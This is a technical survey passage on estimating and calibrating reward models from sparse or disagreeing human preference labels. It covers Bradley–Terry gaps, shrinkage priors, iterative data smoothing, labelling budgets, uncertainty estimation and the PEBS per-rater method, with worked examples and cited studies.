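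Learning a person's taste requires several of their labels, which conflicts with the best way to estimate an average. Barreto and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of labels, a reward model's measured loss is closest to its true loss when every label comes from a different person. If the loss has a variance of 0.2 within a person and 0.05 between people, the standard error of the average loss over 10,000 labels is 0.005 with one label from each of 10,000 people, 0.008 with ten labels from each of 1,000, and 0.023 with a hundred labels from each of 100. Ten labels per person reduce precision relatively little and can be enough to reveal a strong taste, as in the example of the short answers.

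## Prompts and response pairs with few labels

Labels can be as sparse for each response pair as they are for each annotator. In many preference datasets, each pair has a label from only one person. That label shows which response the person preferred, but not how strongly people in general would prefer it.

### One label and an infinite gap

Suppose an annotator compares responses A and B and chooses A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this label rises with the reward gap between A and B, reaching 99.995% at a gap of 10. No finite gap maximizes this probability, so the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist.

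When a pair of responses has several labels, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap is finite only if the labels disagree. If $k$ out of $n$ labels favour response A, the estimate is $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is 1.10 for three out of four but infinite for four out of four. Even when the true gap is 1, four independent labels all agree 29% of the time.

Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, state the general condition that for finite estimates to exist, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. Three responses meet this condition if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but two responses with a single label cannot meet it.

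*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which one label can make a system choose the wrong option. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. The thousand comparisons put the estimated gap between options 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1. Whichever option wins the single comparison is estimated to be infinitely better than the other. Option 3 wins with probability 0.27, and a system that picks the option with the highest estimated reward will then always pick option 3 and get a reward of 0 instead of 1.

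The estimate is poor even when the label matches the more likely result. It assigns zero probability to a result that happens 27% of the time, so its expected log-loss on new comparisons is infinite.

The risk grows with the number of rarely compared options. If ten options each have a true reward of 0 and have been compared once with option 1, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be estimated to be infinitely better than option 1, and a procedure that searches for high scores will find it.

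### A prior on the gap

A prior keeps the estimate finite. If gaps follow a standard normal distribution before we see any labels, the most probable gap after one label for A maximises $-\log(1+e^{-d}) - d^2/2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

The solution is 0.40, or a 60% chance of preferring A, as it was for an annotator's liking for length after one label.

| Labels for A | Gap without a prior | Gap with the prior | Predicted preference for A |
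|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 of 4 | infinite | 1.04 | 74% |
| 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 62% |
| 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 72% |
| 731 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 73% |

By 100 labels the prior makes little difference, and by 1,000 it hardly matters.

A prior centred on zero shrinks the estimate but doesn't change its direction. If option 3 wins its only comparison in the three-option example, a standard normal prior on the gap between the two compared options still leaves option 3 ahead by 0.40.

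We can do better by putting the prior on each option's reward, because the thousand comparisons with option 2 are evidence that option 1 is above average. Which option the system picks then depends on the prior variance of the rewards. If the variance is 1/3, option 1 stays ahead of option 3 by 0.22 despite the unlucky label, but if it is 1, option 3 comes out ahead by 0.18. This kind of evidence comes from comparisons with a third response, so it isn't available for a prompt with only two.

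The variance of the gaps should be estimated from the data, but one label per pair isn't enough to do this, just as one label per person isn't enough to estimate how much tastes vary. Collecting second labels solves this problem. Two independent labels on a pair agree 59% of the time if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and 70% of the time if it is 2. With second labels on 1,000 pairs, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases easily.

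### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no explicit prior. Training starts with ordinary labels, which are 1 for the response the annotator chose and 0 for the other. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces every label $y$ with a mixture of its old value and the model's current prediction $p$:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y_{\text{old}} + \beta\,p$$

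Zhu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.7$ for language models. If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 60% after the first pass, its label drops from 1 to 0.72. The next pass trains on 0.72, so it increases the gap by less.

The outcome depends on whether the model or the labels change faster. When a pair has been compared many times, the model learns the gap while the labels have barely moved, so its prediction ends up near the observed frequency. When a pair has been compared only once, the label drops to the model's prediction before the gap has grown much.

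We can work out where a pair with one label ends up if it has its own gap and the steps are small. Each pass raises the gap by $\alpha(y-p)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and lowers the label by $\beta(y-p)$. The gap therefore always equals $\alpha/\beta$ times the distance the label has fallen from 1. Both stop moving when the label equals the prediction, which gives

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

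This is the equation for a normal prior with variance $\alpha/\beta$. If the two step sizes are equal, the pair ends at a gap of 0.40 and a preference of 60%, as before. In this simple case, iterative data smoothing is a form of shrinkage, and the ratio of the step sizes sets its strength.

Zhu and colleagues instead prove that the method settles only when all rewards are equal, so training has to stop before it erases what the model has learned. But their proof covers pairs with labels on both sides, and its equations give the two sides mirror-image soft labels, whereas their stated algorithm moves both sides toward the same prediction. Following the algorithm leads to the shrinkage result for those pairs too.

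Stopping ordinary training early also limits the damage from a single label. Zhu and colleagues show that after one step from equal rewards, each option's estimate is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-option example, this net score is typically about +462 for option 1 and −462 for option 2, and it is either +1 or −1 for option 3, which was compared only once. Option 1 is far ahead whatever the result of that comparison. But option 3 is also far ahead of option 2, although their true rewards are the same, because a rarely compared option stays near its starting value. The protection against single labels may help explain why developers often train reward models for only one or two passes.

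Zhu and colleagues first tested smoothing in a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options. Ordinary training overfitted, so its predictions on new comparisons got worse as training continued, while the smoothed version kept improving and led to the best option. They ran only one random draw per setting, and the results depend heavily on the draw.

Their second test used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while smoothing kept reducing the loss. They then took the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss and trained a small language model against it. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary reward models but kept rising with smoothed ones. On a second dataset,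 of summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed little in accuracy, but the language models trained against them differed noticeably in true reward.

The labels in these language-model tests came from a larger reward model with 6 billion parameters, not from people. This gave Zhu and colleagues a true reward to measure against, but it also guaranteed that the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model and that annotators did not differ. Smoothing doesn't distinguish mistaken labels from sound ones that the model being trained has yet to learn, so it softens both.

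### Shrinking many comparisons together

When many comparisons link the same items, the errors in the items' estimated strengths are correlated. Ragain and colleagues illustrate this with the NFL, the professional American football league. Teams mostly play within their own conference, which is one half of the league. The data may therefore show clearly which of two teams in one conference is better but provide little information about how the two conferences compare. A separate shrinkage weight for each team would not account for these correlated errors.

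Their method first fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood and then shrinks all the strengths at once:

$$\hat\gamma_{\text{shrunk}} = (I-R)\,\hat\gamma + R\,u, \qquad R = \Sigma(\Sigma + A)^{-1}$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is the list of fitted strengths and $u$ is the common value they shrink toward. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the estimation errors vary together, and $A$ describes how the true strengths vary. With a single item, $R$ is $V/(V+\tau^2)$, so the formula reduces to the ordinary shrinkage weight.

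The difficult part is estimating $\Sigma$. One approach is to resample the real games many times, refit the model each time and see how much the strengths change. But in the 2016 season, each NFL team played 10 of its 16 games against opponents it met only once. If every resample keeps the same fixtures, those games always have the same result, so the estimate misses their noise. Ragain and colleagues avoid this by simulating new results from the fitted model. Calculating the uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood is faster.

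The table gives the reduction in squared error, compared with maximum likelihood, for predictions of win rates in held-out games. For baseball, the win rate is how often a batter reaches base or a pitcher prevents it.

| Way of estimating the uncertainty | NFL football | NBA basketball | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling real results | 0.9% | 4.7% | – |
| Simulating new results | 16.8% | 9.1% | – |
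| Curvature of the likelihood | 15.5% | 5.2% | 17.2% |

Basketball teams had about 40 games each in the training half of the data, compared with 8 for football teams, so their estimates had less noise for shrinkage to remove. For individual games, the best reduction in error was 9.2% in football and less than 1% in basketball. In simulated football seasons with known team strengths, shrinkage cut the error in the estimated strengths by 51% but the error in the win probabilities by only 12%. A large improvement in estimated rewards may therefore lead to a much smaller improvement in predicted preferences.

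The method starts from the maximum-likelihood fit, so it can't correct an infinite estimate. For baseball, Ragain and colleagues had to leave out players who won or lost every matchup. These were about 41% of the batters but accounted for only 1.6% of the data. The same rule would leave out every response in a preference dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair. Such data need a prior inside the fit or a model that links the pairs.

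Researchers already apply the ordinary shrinkage formula to individual prompts in reinforcement learning, but with automatic rewards instead of human judgments. In these methods, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and training favours the answers that score above a baseline, usually the prompt's own average. That average is noisy when there are few answers, so *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks it toward the average over all prompts. With eight answers per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for the usual method, but with 32 answers it averaged 62.4%, compared with 62.9%. Han, Zhou and colleagues also order the training data by topic, because one average for easy and very hard problems is a poor target. Zeng and colleagues leave the answer being scored out of its own baseline,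 which keeps the training signal unbiased, and report 11% to 67% less variance in the updates. A program checked the answers in nearly all of these experiments, although a reward model trained on preferences scored them in one of Zeng and colleagues' tests. These results support the formula when there are few scores per prompt, but they don't show how well it handles human disagreement.

### What the network already pools

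A neural reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, as in the reward-feature model, but with one list of weights $w$ for everyone. If $x$ is the difference between the features of A and B, the gap is $w \cdot x$. A label on one pair changes the weights that all pairs share, so it also changes the gap of every pair with similar features.

Suppose there are two features, each weight has a standard normal prior, and an annotator prefers A in a pair with $x = (1, 0)$. The most probable weights are then (0.40, 0). The predicted gap rises from zero to 0.32 for an unlabelled pair with $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ and stays at zero for one with $x = (0, 1)$. The prior on the weights makes this a hierarchical model of the gaps, in which pairs share information in proportion to the overlap between their features, so a reward model can learn from prompts with one label each.

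Shared features alone don't remove the problem of infinite gaps. If the network can fit every label, larger weights always fit slightly better, and the gaps grow without limit again. Developers usually prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large weights.

The shrinkage formula gives a prompt's own labels a known weight, which depends on the number of labels and on two variances that we can estimate and check. In a network, the weight depends on which prompts the network represents as similar, how long training lasts and the step size. An unusual prompt, such as a question about the dose of a drug for a parrot, might borrow from questions about doses for people, which could be a dangerous guide. It might instead borrow mainly from answers with a similar tone and length, if those are the features the network represents best. The network's single score doesn't show which of these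 happened or how much evidence supports it.

We could make the weighting explicit by shrinking estimates toward the network's prediction, just as we can shrink them toward a group average instead of the population mean. Suppose the network predicts a gap of 1 in favour of A, and a single new label favours B. The best estimate falls from 1 to 0.83 if the true gaps scatter around the network's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 0.40 if the standard deviation is 1. The scatter is probably larger for unusual prompts, so their own labels should count for more. Measuring the scatter requires several labels on at least some prompts of each kind.

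### More prompts or more labels

A developer with a fixed budget can label many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. The better choice depends on what the labels are for. Suppose gaps vary around a shared effect with variance 1, and each label adds noise with a variance of about 5, which is roughly right for choices between fairly similar responses. The table shows what a developer can get from 10,000 labels under these assumptions.

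| Labels per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the shared effect | Error variance of a labelled prompt's own gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.030 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.33 |

As with annotators, spreading the labels as widely as possible is best for learning anything the prompts have in common. This matters most for a reward model, which mainly has to score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Repeated labels are better for learning about a particular prompt, such as one in a test set.

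Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, study whether to collect more items or more ratings per item when the aim is to show reliably that one model is better than another. They resample real human ratings to simulate both the human reference and a good model's answers. They simulate a worse model in the same way, but randomly change a fraction of its answers. They then find how many ratings are needed for a statistical test to detect the difference, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from 1 to 100 ratings per item.

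Their resampling has several levels because the same person usually rates many items. In DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of all 350 conversations, they draw conversations and people separately and keep each person's ratings together. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch, they draw whole batches first, then comments and people within them. For comparison, they also draw raters separately for each item, which ignores who gave which rating.

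The table shows the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference when 30% of the worse model's answers had changed and the resampling preserved which raters rated which items. Accuracy compares the most common rating for each item, while distribution error compares the full distribution of ratings.

| | Total ratings | Items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 125 | 40 |
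| DICES, distribution error | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments, distribution error | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

Ignoring raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. A harsh rater affects every item in a batch, so the ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would. For accuracy on toxic comments, 500 ratings seemed to be enough when 2,500 were needed. When the difference between the models was smaller, 25,000 ratings seemed to be enough to detect it using accuracy on DICES, but even 50,000 were too few when the resampling kept each person's ratings together.

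Pandita and colleagues advise people who create evaluation datasets to consider having more annotators rate each item. Their results support this for measures that compare whole distributions, but one rating per item was best for accuracy on toxic comments. The advice also doesn't carry over directly to training, because their simulations didn't involve training a reward model on the ratings.

For training, a reasonable plan is to collect one label for most prompts and labels from at least two people for a random subset. The repeated labels can be used to estimate how much the gaps vary, which determines how strong the prior should be. Labelling 9,000 pairs once and 1,000 of them a second time uses the same budget as 10,000 single labels and raises the standard error of the shared effect by only a few percent.

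A developer can also choose which pairs to label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with known values. Its best method works in rounds and pairs items whose current scores make the result hard to predict. This method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. The saving would probably be smaller for a reward model, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, whereas the simulation could compare any two items and had no network to share information between them. A single label is also most likely to favour the worse response when the pair is close, so a dataset of close pairs depends even more on pooling.

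## Effects on the calibration of reward models

So far we have mostly judged estimates by their squared error. But developers use a reward model's scores to order responses, to predict how often people will prefer one response to another, and sometimes to predict the rating a person would give. A statistical correction can improve the scores for one of these uses without affecting the others.

### Ranking, probabilities and ratings

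Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the annotator's preferred response higher. Preference probabilities are calibrated if, for example, annotators prefer a response in 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% probability of being preferred. Scores are calibrated to a person's scale if they match the ratings that person would give.

Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 2 and 1. An annotator prefers A 73% of the time and gives each response an average rating of 50 plus ten times its reward.

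| | Higher score | Predicted preference for A | Predicted ratings of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards (2 and 1) | A | 73% | 70 and 60 |
| Both multiplied by 3 | A | 95% | 110 and 80 |
| 5 added to both | A | 73% | 120 and 110 |

The ranking is the same in every row. Multiplying the rewards makes the model overconfident, while adding a constant only affects the predicted ratings. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single score is therefore not a probability, and a system that blocks responses below some threshold must first convert scores into probabilities.

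One such step is Platt scaling, which multiplies the score difference by a fitted constant and adds another before applying the logistic function. *WildReward* (2026) fits the two constants on half of a test set and reports a calibration error below 3% on the other half. This corrects a model that is too confident about everything, but not one that is too confident about one person's choices and underconfident about another's.

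The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, we sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins. The order of two responses in a pair is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, counts every pair twice, once in each order, and an 80% prediction that A is preferred also counts as a 20% prediction that B is preferred.

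A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model can get a perfect calibration score by always predicting the dataset's average, which is 50% when each pair is counted in both orders. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalizes this. If the better response wins 73% of the time in every pair, always predicting 50% scores 0.25, while predicting 73% for the better response scores about 0.20 (lower is better).

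When annotators disagree, it is less clear what the predictions should match. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes the objection that calibration error is then ill-defined, because there is no single correct label. It keeps the measure by comparing predictions with the label of a randomly chosen annotator. This seems right for preferences, since a prediction of 70% for A then means that 70% of people's choices go to A. But such a prediction can be correct for the population as a whole without matching any individual's probability of choosing A.

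### When people have different gaps

Suppose half of the annotators have a reward gap of 1 between A and B and the other half have a gap of 5. The first group prefers A 73.1% of the time and the second 99.3%, for an average of 86%. A pooled Bradley–Terry model with plenty of labels will learn the gap that corresponds to 86%, which is 1.8. The average gap is 3, which corresponds to preferring A 95% of the time.

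The two averages differ because the logistic curve flattens at high probabilities. Raising the gap from 3 to 5 adds only 4 percentage points, while lowering it from 3 to 1 subtracts 22. Any symmetric spread of gaps around a positive average therefore moves the population's preference toward 50%.

The pooled model's 86% is the correct probability for an annotator we know nothing about. It is too high for the first group and too low for the second, and a model with good estimates of each person's gap would fix both errors. But a hierarchical model can easily do worse than the pooled one for a new annotator. If it puts the average gap it has learned, 3, into the formula, it will predict 95%. To get 86%, it has to average the probabilities over the gaps the new annotator might have.

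The compression of large gaps can also change a ranking. Suppose both groups prefer C to B by a gap of 2, which means they choose C 88% of the time, and annotators have compared A and C only with B. The pooled model puts A 1.8 above B and C 2.0 above B, so it ranks C first, even though A's average reward is higher by 1. If annotators compared A and C directly, they would choose A 61% of the time.

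Developers sometimes make a reward model's probabilities less accurate before training starts by replacing several people's labels with the majority's choice. If each of three annotators picks A 70% of the time, the majority picks A 78% of the time. A model trained on majority labels will therefore learn a reward gap of 1.29, when individual choices imply a gap of 0.85.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to compare reward models trained on majority labels with reward models trained on every label. They classified 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's as having diverging preferences, and attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as length, format and vague prompts. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the average probability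 that the model gave to the response it scored higher was 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%.

Training on every label therefore made the models less confident on agreed and contested pairs alike, but Zhang and colleagues found that they still didn't distinguish well between the two. A model trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they diverged.

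Part of this result would occur even with a perfect model. If every pair had a true gap of 1, four annotators would all agree on 29% of the pairs and split on the rest by chance, and the correct prediction would be 73% for every pair. The result reflects an error in the models only to the extent that the text shows which pairs are contested. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards, and these were noticeably better at identifying contested pairs, so the text does show this to some degree.

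Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured the error in the probabilities more directly in *Beyond the Binary*. They asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. An older reward model missed the average estimate by 26 percentage points when the prompt had several good answers and by 16 points when it had one. They then had a language model judge each training pair ten times and used the agreement among its judgments to widen the reward gaps on uncontested pairs. This cut the error to 23 points for prompts with several good answers and barely changed it for prompts with one. The annotators' average is a rough standard, since three people may also misjudge what the public prefers.

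If several annotators have labelled each pair of responses, a developer can train a model to predict the share who chose response A. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this with a language-model judge that outputs a probability as text. With three annotators, the share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so for any one pair it is a poor estimate of the probability that an annotator would choose A. But the errors average out over similar pairs if the model is trained with log-loss or the Brier score.

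*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia et al., 2025) uses calibration in another sense. It replaces the single reward with a set of reward functions and requires the share of functions that score A above B to match the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, seven out of ten functions should score it higher. A developer can then train a separate language model on each function, whereas a single reward with a well-calibrated gap of 0.85 still leads the optimiser to favour A. If each function could copy one of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the share favouring A would typically be within 10 percentage points of the population's. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which label, but as a result it can't recover the preferences of actual people.

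### Treating an estimate as exact

In the second kind of error, everyone may have the same gap, but we don't know what it is. Suppose our estimate of the gap is 3, with a standard deviation of 2. Putting 3 into the formula gives a probability of 95%. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, averaging the probability over the plausible gaps gives 87%.

The arithmetic is nearly the same as before, because gaps of 1 and 5 also have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. But the remedy is different, because more labels will shrink the standard deviation of an estimate without making two groups of people agree.

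Shrinkage improves the estimate but doesn't solve this problem alone, because we still have to average over the remaining uncertainty. Averaging often makes little difference. With a standard normal prior and one label for A, the most probable gap of 0.40 gives a 60% chance that the next label will also favour A, and averaging gives 59%. Averaging matters when the estimated gap and its uncertainty are both large.

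To do the averaging, we need to know how uncertain the network's weights are, but ordinary training gives only a single best value for each one. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) estimate this uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. After training, they measure how sharply the loss curves around the best weights and treat the weights as normally distributed, with a smaller variance where the loss curves more sharply. Doing this for a whole language model would take too much computation, so they do it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights.

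In the earlier example, one annotator preferred A in a pair that differed by 1 on a single feature. The best weight for that feature was 0.40, and the Laplace approximation gives it a standard deviation of 0.90. For a new pair that differs by 5 on the same feature, the predicted gap is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The formula gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance of being preferred if we ignore the uncertainty and about 66% if we include it. The uncertainty matters in the same way for a response that is much longer or more elaborate than anything in the training data.

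*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, including this one, on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The calibration error of the predicted probabilities was usually below 0.10 on RewardBench, a standard test set, and no method was best throughout. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 50%. These tests use one winner per pair, so they can't show whether a model correctly predicts how many people would disagree.

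*RewardUQ* also describes a practical problem with measuring uncertainty using an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained separately. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, so the models can give different scores but imply the same preferences. If one model scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, each response's score has a standard deviation of about 7, but the gap is exactly 1 in both models. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero. Calculating the uncertainty of the gap directly would be safer still.

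In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) predicted a range for each rating. Their model output a series of quantiles, and they used held-out ratings to widen the range until it contained the true rating 90% of the time. They kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges. On these, the model explained 54% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, compared with 36% on a randomly chosen half. The best of the other methods reached 53%.

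Pan and colleagues want to use the ranges in training, by multiplying how far a response's score lies from the average of its group by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

This is the same shrinkage weight, applied to a response instead of an annotator. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is half the width of the range divided by a constant. Their formula uses the whole width, which makes the noise variance four times too large, so a response that should have a weight of 0.5 gets 0.2. A range can also be wide because people disagree about the response, rather than because the model's prediction is uncertain. Their reported experiments cover only the predictions, so they don't show whether the weights improve a language model.

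### PEBS on PRISM

Raj's PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, is the most direct test of shrinkage on reward-model scores, and it aims at people's own rating scales. It leaves the reward model alone and fits a straight line for each person:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $s_{ji}$ is person $j$'s rating of response $i$, and $\hat r(x_{ji})$ is the reward model's score for it. The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of rating points this person adds for each unit of reward. The offset $\beta_j$ is the rating they would give a response with zero reward.

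Raj first trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on PRISM's pooled preferences. It picked the preferred response in 64% of pairs from people it hadn't seen. He then fitted each person's line by least squares, which also gives the sampling variance of the slope:

$$V(\hat\alpha_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(\hat r)}$$

He estimates the variance of the true slopes by matching moments, as described earlier, and shrinks each slope toward a common average. He does the same for the offsets separately, which is reasonable because slopes and offsets were almost uncorrelated across people (correlation 0.09).

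Slopes are harder to learn than offsets. Their estimated variance is 26.2, and $\sigma^2$ is about 552. If the responses that a person rated have reward scores with a variance of 1, the weight on the person's own slope is 0.22 after six ratings and 0.70 after 50, compared with 0.56 and 0.91 for offsets. The weight on the slope is even lower if the responses all had similar scores, because ratings of equally good responses don't show how much a person's ratings change with quality.

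The table shows the errors on held-out ratings for 1,394 people, in points on the 100-point scale.

| | Typical error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score without a fitted line | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everyone (complete pooling) | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person (no pooling) | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| PEBS (partial pooling) | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

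Most of the improvement comes from letting the fit differ between people. Shrinkage then lowers the error from 23.73 to 23.33, a 1.7% reduction. Unpooled fits are helped by the PRISM data, whose participants gave nearly 50 ratings each on average. In Raj's test with smaller samples, separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match one line for everyone, while PEBS beat the common line from five ratings. PEBS does worse than pooling at around three ratings, so Raj advises using the common line until a person has given five.

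Nearly all of the gain comes from adjusting for how generously each person rates. Shrinking the offsets alone gives a gain of 7.46%, and shrinking the slopes alone gives 0.74%. The gain from the offsets remains even when Raj shuffles the reward scores so that they mean nothing, because learning that someone usually rates 15 points below average doesn't require a reward model. Only the gain from the slopes depends on the reward being informative. The squared typical error falls from 651 for the common line to 544 for PEBS, and this drop of 107 is close to the offsets' estimated variance of 115.7, as expected if the offsets account for most of the gain.

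The 8.58% gain was measured on ratings held out at random, so the method had usually seen other ratings from the same conversation. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. Almost a third of the gain therefore came from something the ratings in one conversation share, such as the topic or how well the models handled it, and not from a stable habit of the person. Predicting each person's later ratings from their earlier ones gave a gain of 7.55%. The 5.88% figure seems the fairest for a user who returns with a new question. P-GenRM, the personalised reward model described earlier, reached 8.13% on the same test, but it needs extra computation for each prediction, whereas PEBS needs only two stored numbers per person.

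### Where PEBS replicates and where it fails

On the PluriHarms harm ratings, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. This is a useful check because everyone rated the same prompts, so a person's offset can't reflect the questions they chose to ask. Here, though, the gain came only from shrinking the offsets and slopes together. Shrinking either alone made the predictions worse than the common line's.

That is hard to reconcile with Raj's own formula for forecasting the benefit, which adds a gain from the slopes to a gain from the offsets and allows neither to be negative. The formula still predicted the total well, at 8.81% against an observed 8.64% in a slightly different test. An accurate forecast of the total therefore does not prove that the model behind it is right.

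Results on the conversations in OASST2, another public dataset, depended heavily on the set-up. PEBS gained 1.21% in one test and 8.33% in another, which used a different predictor, set of people and way of holding out ratings.

MultiPref was the exception, with a predicted gain of 17.96% and an observed gain of 0.47%. Raj blames its five-level preference scale, which violates the assumption of normally distributed ratings. That may not be the whole explanation, because the shrinkage formula for the expected squared error doesn't need normality. An error this large suggests that the estimated variances were wrong, as they would be if an annotator's labels weren't independent of one another. MultiPref's labels are also comparisons, so they offer no gain from accounting for annotators' generosity, which supplied most of the gain on PRISM.

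PEBS also made predictions much worse with some base models (the language models Raj built the reward model from). He tested this on HelpSteer2, which contains scores for each response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. He treated these five qualities as if they were five raters. The table shows the change in accuracy on coherence.

| Base model | Trained to predict coherence | Trained to predict verbosity |
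|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42% | +43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +20% | +42% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | +43% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | +43% |

A change of −171% means the error was 2.7 times as large as with the common line. The gain for Mistral was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Training on verbosity improved the coherence predictions, but the verbosity predictions then got worse on all four models, by 33% to 84%.

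The two models that failed on coherence gave almost the same score to every response. This is a plausible cause of the failure, because fitting a slope to such scores means dividing by a number close to zero, though Raj treats the link only as a correlation. The test is weak evidence about human annotators, since five "raters" are far too few to estimate a population variance, and coherence and verbosity are not exchangeable. With real people on PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS had a positive gain with all three reward models Raj tried. The practical lesson is to check that a reward model's scores vary before fitting slopes to them.

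### What the gain means for training

Predicting someone's ratings 8.58% more accurately would be valuable in systems that show users predicted ratings or ask for help when the predicted rating is low. We can work out much of the effect on training a language model from the equation of the line.

If the slope is positive, a higher reward always means a higher predicted rating, so PEBS never changes which of two responses a person is predicted to prefer, or which of n responses best-of-n selection returns. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM pairs, where accuracy is 68.34% both before and after shrinkage. (One participant out of 1,394 ended up with a slightly negative slope.) Averaging everyone's predicted ratings of each response also preserves the original reward's order, because the average of many lines is itself a line.

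The offset, as we saw with choices, cancels when we compare two scores for the same person:

$$(\alpha_j r_A + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j r_B + \beta_j) = \alpha_j(r_A - r_B)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only this difference, so the offsets, which supply most of the gain on ratings, can't affect it. Raj reports that the loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, while the median change was close to zero, and attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets. If both scores in a pair come from the same person's line, that attribution can't be right, and any improvement has to come from the slopes.

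Even the slopes are an imperfect correction for choices. They are in rating points, so we first have to divide them by a typical slope. Otherwise, the formula would turn a difference of ten points into a preference of 99.995%. The result serves as the multiplier $s_j$ in the reliability model. But a person can have a low slope because they use only the ratings from 40 to 60. If their noise is compressed in the same proportion, they choose between two responses as consistently as anyone else, and the slope makes the model underconfident about their choices. The right multiplier would depend on the slope relative to the person's own noise, but PEBS assumes that everyone has the same noise.

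Raj also argues that the correction changes policy training, the stage at which developers train the language model itself, because the algorithms use the size of a score and not just its rank. That is true of some algorithms, but the effect on training depends on whether the slope and offset cancel out in the calculation.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, subtracts the average score of a prompt's responses from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a good response scores 8, a padded one scores 20 and the group's average is 9. After this step, the good response has −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66. Doubling every score and adding 10 changes the scores to 26 and 50 and the average to 28, but the results are still −0.15 and +1.66, so both parts of the PEBS correction cancel exactly.

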